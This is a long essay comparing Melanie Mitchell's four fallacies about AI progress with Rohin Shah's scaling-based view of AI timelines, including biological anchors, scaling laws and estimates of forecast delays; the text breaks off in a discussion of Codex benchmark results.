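# Rohin Shah's reply to Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think"

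## Mitchell's argument: four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts

In April 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, posted *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a paper on why artificial intelligence (AI) keeps arriving later than its builders expect. Mitchell (2021) blames four fallacies about intelligence, which she finds among experts as well as journalists and the public. Rohin Shah was then a researcher at DeepMind and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. The opinions in it were his own and not DeepMind's, according to a disclaimer in the newsletter's *A Minecraft benchmark for algorithms that learn*. Their exchange is about timing, in particular whether Mitchell's fallacies undermine forecasts that human-level AI will come from training ever larger models.

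Mitchell explained in an interview that year (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 036*) that the "AI" in her title means what the field's founders wanted in the 1950s, such as a robot housekeeper or the computer in *Star Trek* that can answer any question. Researchers now call this human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.

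### Springs and winters

Mitchell starts with predictions that failed. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted that self-driving cars would make its readers permanent back-seat passengers from 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. Neither prediction came true. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years.

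Such predictions come in waves. In an "AI spring", an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to promise rapid progress, and governments and companies invest heavily. Then progress stalls, funding and jobs become scarce, and an "AI winter" begins. One winter began in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few kinds of problem the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, could solve, and official reviews in Britain and the United States criticized the field. Another began in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

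The second of these winters matters more for her argument because she explains why it happened. Companies had invested in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. The specialists also relied on a lot of background knowledge they weren't aware of having, so the rules left it out and the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell calls this missing knowledge common sense, and she thinks AI still lacks it.

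Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, brought the next AI spring from about 2010. Mitchell thinks these networks are brittle, as earlier AI systems were. She attributes much of this to shortcut learning, in which a network gets right answers from statistical regularities in its data without learning the intended skill. For example, a network might identify cows by the grass behind them and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Optimism about AI returned with deep learning. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060.

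The history of failed AI predictions can't show that those respondents were wrong. People also made many failed predictions of powered flight before someone flew. Mitchell's case for doubting the current forecasts therefore has to depend on the fallacies.

### "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence"

When a machine does something impressive in one area, people tend to conclude that the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. Mitchell illustrates this with announcements that describe new systems as steps toward something larger. Commentators called Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the first step of a revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was described as a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this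 the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

The argument goes back to the early years of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) answered researchers who spoke openly of a continuum of intelligence, with their programs at the low end and people further along. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of a leading anthology, defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, a man who climbs a tree is making progress toward the moon.

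The tree story proves nothing on its own, because it works only for a listener who already knows that climbing a tree won't get you to the moon. So Dreyfus gave a reason to think AI was in the same position. Chess programs worked by "counting out" moves and replies, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead. A human player first notices which part of the board looks promising, then considers fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus argued that this noticing is a different kind of process, which digital computers could not carry out. If so, programs would succeed where counting out was feasible and run into trouble elsewhere, and their successes would not show that they could solve the remaining problems.

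Dreyfus's record is mixed. He thought chess was largely out of reach for digital computers working alone, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus was wrong about where the limit lay, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing besides play chess, which fits his warning about how far success in one area carries over to others. AI researchers disputed his claims from the start. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) described the 1965 paper as the revival of an old game of inventing curious arguments, and mocked the idea that a computer-controlled arm would be too slow for ping-pong.

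Mitchell repeats the analogy but omits most of the reasoning behind it. Her discussion is three paragraphs long and keeps Dreyfus's remark that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum. After Eevee🔹 (2021) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that the brevity made this fallacy hard to evaluate. That seems right, and it's a pity, because this fallacy matters more to forecasters than anything else in the paper. If improving today's systems doesn't lead toward AGI at all, forecasters can't use the rate of improvement to predict when AGI will arrive.

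### "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard"

People judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels to them. Minsky summarized what AI researchers had learned as "easy things are hard". People can make sense of a scene or avoid bumping into others on a crowded pavement with no conscious thought, but these tasks have proved very difficult to automate, more so than chess and complicated mathematics. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests while lacking the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

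Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of experience in surviving, and they work mostly outside awareness. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top, but people can observe it in themselves, so they assume it is the difficult part. Mitchell argues that Simon made this mistake when he said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognize your mother. She argues that the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng made it too, when he suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

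Mitchell's best example is the board game Go. Researchers at DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had beaten the top human players, described Go as among "the most challenging of domains". She asks for whom it is challenging, and offers charades as a counterexample, which she takes from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Charades requires acting, language and theory of mind (the ability to work out what somebody else is thinking). She pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that a six-year-old can play it, and she considered it far beyond any AI of 2021.

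Mitchell's list of comparatively easy tasks includes translation between hundreds of languages. In 1965, however, Dreyfus called machine translation the field's most unequivocal failure, and classed translation proper with the everyday, context-dependent skills that digital computers could not master. So tasks can move from one list to the other, and nobody seems to have a reliable way to predict which will move next. Moravec's paradox is a good reason to distrust human effort as a measure of difficulty for machines, but it doesn't supply a better measure. Mitchell includes the search for one among her open questions.

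### "The lure of wishful mnemonics"

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that the program understood something. He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still persuade anyone, including themselves, that it implemented some part of understanding. He called names like "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics. Another of his examples, which appears in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, is a program that represents that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels. Changing STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves the program's structure the same, but removes the English label that made the program seem to know something about happiness.

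Mitchell thinks the habit of describing machines with words for human thought is everywhere in modern AI. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher talked about when the program "thought" it would win. She questions even the word "learning." A person who has learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, but in machine learning this is a separate research problem, called transfer learning, that was still unsolved in 2021. Mitchell accepts that engineers may use such words as shorthand, but she worries that they mislead both the public and the engineers themselves.

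For forecasting, the names of tests probably matter more than the names of programs, since people use test scores to judge how far the field has come. Mitchell's examples are three widely used language tests named after the skills they are meant to measure: GLUE, which is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, a reading comprehension test called RACE, and Stanford's Question Answering Dataset. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people, typically Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, on all three, and CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests cover only very limited versions of those skills, and programs can score well on many of them through shortcuts. This is the easiest of Mitchell's complaints to check, because researchers can rewrite the questions so that the shortcut fails and see whether the score drops.

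Jim Rutt, who interviewed Mitchell, objected that a bad habit of naming isn't really a fallacy. She agreed and called it a cousin of one instead.

### "Intelligence is all in the brain"

The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the assumption that thinking happens only in the brain, while the body just delivers inputs and carries out instructions. Allen Newell and Simon built early AI on a version of this assumption. They hypothesized that a symbol-manipulating system, much like a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires. Neural networks later replaced symbol manipulation, but they also lack bodies, and Mitchell compares them to the philosopher's brain in a vat.

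Mitchell contrasts this with embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body, perception, action and emotion as well as the brain. Neuroscientists have found extensive links between the brain structures that control cognition and those that control sensing and movement. Linguists have found that everyday talk about abstract things is full of bodily metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea. This evidence is about human minds, and it is less clear how much it applies to machines.

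Here Mitchell takes on arguments from computing power. If intelligence is all in the brain, then one might hope to build hardware that matches the brain and then find the software to run on it. Her first example is a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI would be able to do various human tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion arithmetic operations per second, is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Mitchell comments, "No body needed!" Her other example is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. He said that the brain has trillions of connections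 while the biggest networks had billions, and that the hardware people would surely fix that.

Mitchell's objection fits Hinton's remark better than Carlsmith's estimate, because only Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software. She quotes him saying that this software may be very hard to create. His hardware estimate could be correct even if nobody ever finds that software without giving a machine a body to learn with.

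Mitchell had given a talk with the same title at a Santa Fe workshop in March 2021. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarize the talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, and their account of this fallacy is more modest than the paper's. They describe the mistake as expecting machine learning to extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. This is a claim about training that future systems could prove wrong, and it doesn't imply that anything beyond the brain produces intelligence.

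The talk listed five fallacies. The extra one was the belief that intelligence can be characterized "purely", without regard to the limitations, biases or goals of any particular agent. Human learning depends on motives such as curiosity and on strategies such as watching where other people look, and Mitchell thought it hasty to dismiss these as human quirks when any general intelligence might need something similar. In the paper, she makes this point when discussing the body and uses it to criticize two well-known warnings about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines one that restores the climate by getting rid of people. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be so capable and still lack basic common sense. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience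 supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from emotion and culture. She concludes more cautiously that it's "not at all clear" whether the attributes of human intelligence can be separated.

This part of the paper drew most of the hostile responses. Some critics pointed to Stephen Hawking, who did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed. Mitchell called such arguments specious, and the Hawking example is weak because he grew up with a working body before he fell ill.

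### What Mitchell leaves open

Mitchell discusses common sense throughout the paper, most fully at the end. For her, it includes the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causality, objects and other agents, as well as the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. Douglas Lenat's long-running Cyc project tried to state such knowledge in logical form, for example that nobody can be in two places at once, but Mitchell judges that this didn't give computers common sense. She recommends studying how young children develop it.

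Mitchell argues in a footnote that machines need *humanlike* cognition because, if they are to work with us in our world, they will need the basic knowledge on which our own thinking rests. This is plausible for a household robot or a self-driving car. It is much less plausible for a system that proves theorems or writes software, and such a system could change the world a good deal without doing physical tasks such as housework.

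Mitchell also doesn't offer a date, a probability or a model of progress. In the forum thread, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy complained that he couldn't tell whether sceptics such as Mitchell expected AGI later or sooner than the people who publish numbers. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that she occasionally mentions timelines of a century or more. On the podcast, she said that intelligent machines were very possible but a really hard problem. She also repeated someone else's estimate that general AI was 100 Nobel prizes away, but said she didn't know if that was true. A forecaster who accepts her argument about all four fallacies has reason to be less confident, but can't use it to work out how many years to add.

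Mitchell is more careful about scale, the question that matters most to the forecasters, than her jab at Carlsmith suggests. She concludes from the strange errors of deep networks that they don't understand their data as humans do. But she says AI researchers still debate whether more layers and training data could produce such understanding, or whether something more fundamental is missing. Her own leaning is fairly easy to guess, but she gives no argument that would settle the debate.

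## How a scaling-based forecast works

People who forecast AI from scaling assume that larger networks and more data can produce the understanding Mitchell finds missing, at least for practical purposes. This assumption is the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen set out in an essay that Shah summarized in issue 156 of the Alignment Newsletter (July 2021). Branwen claims that once researchers have a network design that works on many kinds of data, they can just keep making it bigger, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. The training objective can be as simple as predicting the next word, provided the data are diverse enough.

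### What a text predictor has to learn

Branwen argues that predicting text very well requires something like intelligence. For example, if a character in a story has six eggs and finds fourteen more, a model that can't add probably won't predict the total. But sums like this are rare in ordinary text, so learning to add barely improves a model's average score. The model will learn it only after using up the easier ways to improve, and getting that far requires a huge model and a huge dataset.

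A model's score is its loss, a measure of prediction error. If a model gives the correct next character a probability p, its loss on that character is log2(1/p) bits. Shah's summary describes a model that predicts text one character at a time from a set of 64. Before training, it gives every character a probability of 1/64, so its loss is 6 bits. Once it learns that spaces and vowels are common and capitals are rare, its loss falls to 4 or 5 bits. After it learns which words exist and some punctuation, its loss falls to 3 or 4 bits, and it produces correctly spelled nonsense.

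To improve further, the model has to use context. It learns that "George W" often continues with "ashington", that verbs have to agree with their subjects, and how people use words like "before" and "after". At around 2 bits it has grammar and the beginnings of meaning. A little later, each sentence sounds human but the sentences don't fit together, so a person who is alive in one may be dead in the next. Fixing such an error improves the model's predictions by perhaps a ten-thousandth of a bit. The human level is about 0.7 bits, though this figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to giving the correct next character a probability of about 62 percent. Branwen thinks most of what we call intelligence lies in the last fractions of a bit.

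This argument concerns what a near-perfect predictor would need to know, and doesn't establish that training will produce one. Shah pointed out that the model might need an absurd number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), or that existing methods might get stuck at 2 bits. He cited research on scaling laws as evidence that neither would happen, along with about 25 examples of large models, including GPT-3, that could do tasks they hadn't been explicitly trained to do.

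### The measured premise and the assumed one

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The exponents α and β are each about a third for large language models, so halving both terms takes about eight times the parameters and eight times the data. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is roughly proportional to N times D, so this costs about 64 times as much compute. The gains are predictable but expensive.

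Researchers have therefore measured that loss falls with compute, although a forecaster still has to extrapolate the curve beyond existing models. The forecast also assumes that a low enough loss brings general ability, but the curve contains no term for reasoning or common sense. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. For example, the sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* lists continued loss scaling as the first step of the enthusiasts' argument, but predicts that bigger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

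People who build these systems still dispute how loss relates to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure. He regards most modern techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success.

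That omission is large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Loss can also improve faster than capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated with a colleague that OpenAI's loss on a sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Radar Digital noted that capability scores did not speed up as much.

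None of this refutes the assumption, since a low enough loss could still be sufficient for general ability even if there are other ways to increase that ability. But it does mean that nobody can predict a particular ability from the loss curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment on OpenAI's graph in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, complained that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

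### Biological anchors

If the loss curve doesn't show how much compute is enough, a forecaster has to get that number from another source. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, took it from biology. In her 2020 draft report, she estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described this as AI that would make economic growth about ten times faster. Shah remarked that her method seems to assume the scaling hypothesis without stating it.

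Cotra's forecast starts by choosing an anchor, a natural quantity that might approximate the computation needed to train a mind. One anchor is a human childhood. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second, thirty years of brain activity (about 10^9 seconds) comes to 10^24 FLOP, before allowing for machines learning more slowly. That is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The largest anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution, roughly 10^41 FLOP. Mitchell's complaint about brain-compute estimates applies to this step, and the range of seventeen orders of magnitude suggests that Cotra didn't put much faith in any single anchor either.

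The anchors given most of the weight lie in between. They assume a network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain does, then use scaling laws to estimate how many data points its training would take. The compute needed for each data point depends on the "effective horizon length", which Shah explained in another issue of the Alignment Newsletter as the number of sequential steps before the system gets feedback on how well it is doing. This is about a second for predicting a word and might be years for running a company. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so moving from one-second to one-year feedback multiplies the compute needed by about 30 million.

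Cotra then gave each anchor a probability. According to a guide from the research group Epoch AI, these probabilities add up to 90 percent, and the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The other half of the forecast is what developers can afford. This is the product of the money they will spend on one training run, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result at about the same pace. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1 percent of a large country's GDP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that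 someone can afford the required computation by that year.

The resulting distribution centred on the 2050s, and Cotra's own median was 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, which moved her median to about 2040. Progress had surprised her, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which accounts for part of the ten-year shift.

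Algorithmic progress was the input that turned out furthest off. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged Cotra's figures for spending and hardware about right, but put algorithmic progress at 200 percent a year where she had assumed 30 percent. Over six years, progress at her rate would reduce the compute needed to a fifth of the original amount, while progress at 200 percent would reduce it to less than a seven-hundredth.

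### What a larger requirement costs in years

A forecast like this makes it possible to put a number on an objection. "Effective compute" means training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose it starts at C and grows g-fold every year, so that after t years it is C × g^t. It reaches a requirement R when

t = ln(R/C) / ln g

If a critic shows that the true requirement is k times larger, R becomes kR, and the date moves back by

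ln k / ln g years.

If g = 4, an illustrative value, and the forecaster has underestimated the requirement by a factor of 100, the delay is ln 100 / ln 4 = 4.61 / 1.39, or about 3.3 years. Even an underestimate by a factor of a million means a delay of only about ten years. Because growth is exponential, a very large error in FLOP can lead to a fairly modest error in time.

How modest depends on g, and recent estimates vary a lot. Cotra's original assumptions imply a g of about 2.5 while spending is still rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Shah co-wrote, gives a more recent estimate. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It then compares models within families of Llama, Meta's open language models, that shared a training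 recipe but differed in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Better algorithms added about 0.297 points a year at fixed compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That figure covers algorithms alone. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year in total, and dividing that by the same slope gives a g of about 26 for algorithms and compute together. The calculation is rough because the two trends come from somewhat different sets of models.

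| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the requirement is 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Cotra's 2020 assumptions) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 15 years |
| 4 (illustrative) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, algorithms only) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 26 (implied by Ho and colleagues' total trend) | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

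The factor of six is uncertain, though, and any single yearly factor is a simplification. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no algorithmic progress, to 50, mostly because the estimated benefit of compute differs among the three Llama families. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year, far below six. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP and included no reinforcement learning. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that small runs may mislead because many innovations that do little at small scale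 help much more at large scale.

Kaplan's article contains no such factor, but it suggests that the growth is coming from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification passed on by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so comparing a 2026 model with them requires converting its compute. At her assumed 30 percent a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 in 2020. At sixfold a year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30, ten thousand times more.

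Growth may not stay constant either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports findings from METR, the evaluation group where she now works. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. If the logarithm of effective compute grows twice as fast, every delay in the table halves. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation now implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected.

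The formula works only when k is finite. If no amount of scaling leads to general intelligence, as Mitchell's argument about the first-step fallacy would imply, there is no delay to calculate, and the doubt belongs in the 10 percent of probability that Cotra set aside. If that share were raised to 50 percent and contributed nothing before 2050, her original even chance of transformative AI by 2050 would fall to about 28 percent.

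## What Shah replied, and whether it answers each fallacy

Mitchell and Shah probably disagree most about how large that share should be. Shah's item on Mitchell's paper isn't in issues 149, 150, 152 to 157, 160 or 162 of the newsletter, so his side of the argument has to come from what he wrote about other people's work, mostly in the same year. None of those passages mentions her, but it is clear which views are his because, under the editorial policy in issue 149, summaries give what the paper's authors would accept and the opinions that follow give what Shah believes.

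### Shah's view of scaling

In July 2021 Shah called the scaling hypothesis the most important one for AI forecasting. A week later, in issue 157 of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he mostly thought "we could build AGI if only we had enough compute".

Shah was clearer about what "enough" meant that August. In *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, Shah (2021) discussed a 2016 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues about a gap between people and machines. A person can learn the Atari game Frostbite in a couple of hours and then, with no more practice, play it with a new aim, such as losing as quickly as possible. The learning algorithms of the time needed far more play just to learn the game. Lake and colleagues attributed the gap to the intuitive physics and psychology that children have before they can talk, and to models of the world that people can reuse and recombine.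 This is close to what Mitchell calls common sense, and like her they want AI researchers to learn from how people learn and think.

Shah liked the paper, but he expected many of these skills to emerge anyway from training very large networks on diverse data. Training them would probably take "truly mind-boggling amounts of compute" by 2021 standards, so hardware and algorithms would first have to improve exponentially. He thought some of the improvement might come from ideas like Lake's. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, and a future design might have a similar built-in bias towards cause and effect.

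So Shah and Mitchell could agree about which abilities were missing, and even about which research would help. They differ on what a new insight would do. Mitchell thinks today's methods may lack something fundamental, while Shah thinks an insight reduces the resources needed to get something that scaling would eventually produce. This disagreement is hard to test because nobody can run the unimproved method at the scale he has in mind.

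Experts were split in much the same way. In *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI*, Shah (2021) summarized Carla Zoe Cremer's survey of 25 experts, conducted in 2019 and early 2020, on whether deep learning could match average adults on cognitive tests relevant to economic work. Optimists talked about scale, while pessimists talked about the need for new insights. Together they named 40 limitations of deep learning. Both camps found support for their own view in five areas (abstraction, generalization, causal models, planning and intervention), so the evidence available then apparently couldn't settle the question.

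### Is there a continuum?

Shah did believe in something like the continuum that Mitchell calls a fallacy. In January 2022, in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he expected AI systems' heuristics to gradually get "less and less shallow" until the systems could make complicated, high-impact plans. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change at some point.

Believing that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum is a fallacy only if the reason for believing it is bad. The people Mitchell criticizes reasoned from one impressive feat, such as Deep Blue's chess. Someone who forecasts from scaling has better evidence, because the loss curve covers many models and is measured on very varied text. The models had also become less narrow. Researchers used to train a separate model for each language task, but by 2021 they could adapt one large model to many of them. In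 issue 162 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized a report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on these "foundation models", which include GPT-3.

Richard Ngo made a similar point in his comment on Mitchell's paper. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input (few-shot learning), so he thought it was misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. But he also thought people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little.

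The few-shot evidence was weaker than it looked, though. The main item in *Alignment Newsletter* #152 was a paper on few-shot learning by Ethan Perez and colleagues, and Shah's headline was that people had overestimated the ability. Researchers had tuned their prompts on large datasets of examples (issue #155), so a model that seemed to need only a few examples was getting help from people who had used many more. In August Shah still cited few-shot learning as a sign that humanlike skills were emerging. An ability can be both real and overestimated, so he didn't contradict himself, but he had less evidence than he seems to have thought.

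Shah had already answered an argument very similar to Mitchell's that spring. Matthew Barnett had suggested that people were overestimating how general recent AI was, just as people in the 1950s and 1960s overestimated what would follow from solving chess. Barnett also thought forecasters had failed to account for this. Shah accepted that people might be overconfident about scaling, but he said they had at least thought hard about it, and that it was one of the central questions in Cotra's work on biological anchors.

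That isn't a good answer to Mitchell, because Cotra's report mostly assumes that some amount of compute would be enough, which Mitchell doubts.

An earlier issue of the Alignment Newsletter contains another argument against sceptics. It describes claims that neural networks are "fundamentally incapable of X" as almost always false, because recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, can in principle encode any computation. A reader objected that a network with finite memory can't do this, but neither can any laptop, so the objection doesn't help the sceptic much. The argument's main weakness is that a network could be able to encode general intelligence even if no practical training method would ever find that encoding, so Mitchell can accept the argument and keep her doubts about training.

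The scaling side does better against people who accept the continuum and still predict a very long wait. One way to forecast AI is to ask experts how much of the distance to human-level AI their subfield has covered, then extrapolate. A typical answer was 5 percent in the twenty years from 1992 to 2012, and together the answers implied another 372 years. Mark Xu and colleagues, whose post Shah summarized in issue 157 of the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out what this would mean. The compute that AI researchers used grew about a thousandfold in those twenty years, so 372 more years of business as usual would multiply it by

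1000^(372/20) ≈ 10^56.

A more careful version of the calculation gives 10^53. Both figures are vastly more than evolution needed to produce people, so the estimate or the straight-line extrapolation must be wrong. The fraction of the problem solved may grow exponentially, as the inputs do.

Shah thought this was a clear refutation, but noted that someone could reply that compute isn't the bottleneck, and that even with infinite compute nobody would know how to build AGI. This is also Mitchell's best answer. She could say that the experts' 5 percent never measured anything, and that loss has the same problem. When she mentioned 100 Nobel prizes to Rutt, she was measuring the remaining distance in discoveries, which nobody can plot against FLOP, but if nobody can measure the distance, she can't know that it is long either.

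### Hard things that may be easy

Extrapolating loss doesn't require guessing which tasks are difficult, so Moravec's paradox can't distort the curve. The paradox matters when the forecaster decides which abilities count as AGI and whether the training data contain them.

Ngo called the paradox important and underrated, but said that it also applies to tasks people find very hard. If chess and Go were easy for machines, other hard tasks, such as research mathematics, could also turn out to be easier for them than they look. Somebody who takes the paradox seriously should therefore expect machines to gain some impressive abilities early, even if some basic ones come late.

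Whether that brings the forecast date closer depends on how transformative AI is defined. Cotra's definition requires AI to speed up economic growth about tenfold. In the same issue that covered Cremer's survey, Shah summarized Tom Davidson's report on whether advanced AI could do this. Most of the growth models Davidson looked at predict explosive growth if AI can replace human workers. But a few tasks that are crucial to growth and that AI can't do might hold it back. Shah noted that the argument depends on AI being able to automate nearly everything a worker does. Moravec's paradox suggests that physical jobs people find easy, like carrying things, making repairs and looking after people, are obvious candidates for such tasks. So AI might be far ahead of people in science for years and still not meet Cotra's definition.

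Mitchell also has a good argument about text, though she doesn't put it this way. People rarely write down what they find easy, so a model trained on text might have the same gap as the old expert systems. Branwen would reply that what people write still depends on what they leave out, so a good enough predictor has to learn that too. Both could be right. If common sense improves predictions by only a tiny fraction of a bit, a model will learn it late, after many things that people find more impressive.

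Early results partly matched Moravec's paradox. According to issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter, when DeepMind trained its Gopher family of language models on a fixed amount of text, larger models did much better on subjects such as medicine and science. Size made little difference to performance on common sense, or even reduced it. But the same was true of mathematics and logical reasoning, which doesn't fit the paradox.

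Moravec's evolutionary explanation can also be roughly quantified. If training had to repeat evolution's work on perception and movement, the relevant anchor would be Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution rather than her 10^24 for a human childhood. With effective compute growing fourfold a year, closing that gap would take about 28 years. It would take longer once spending stopped rising, but even then the explanation would delay the forecast rather than refute it.

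### Misleading names and misleading scores

Unlike most measures of AI progress, loss is not named after a human ability. So the third fallacy is a stronger objection to forecasts that extrapolate benchmark scores than to forecasts that extrapolate loss.

A forecaster could draw a different trend from each of three measures of how well OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write computer programs, does its job. Its researchers tested it on 164 Python problems. As they made the model bigger, its loss fell along a regular curve, but its test scores were less regular. Once a model could solve about 5 percent of the problems, each doubling in size added a roughly constant amount to its score. The best version solved 29 percent of the problems on its first try. With 100 tries, it solved 78 percent when the researchers used the problems' own tests to choose an answer, but only 45 percent when they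 chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability.

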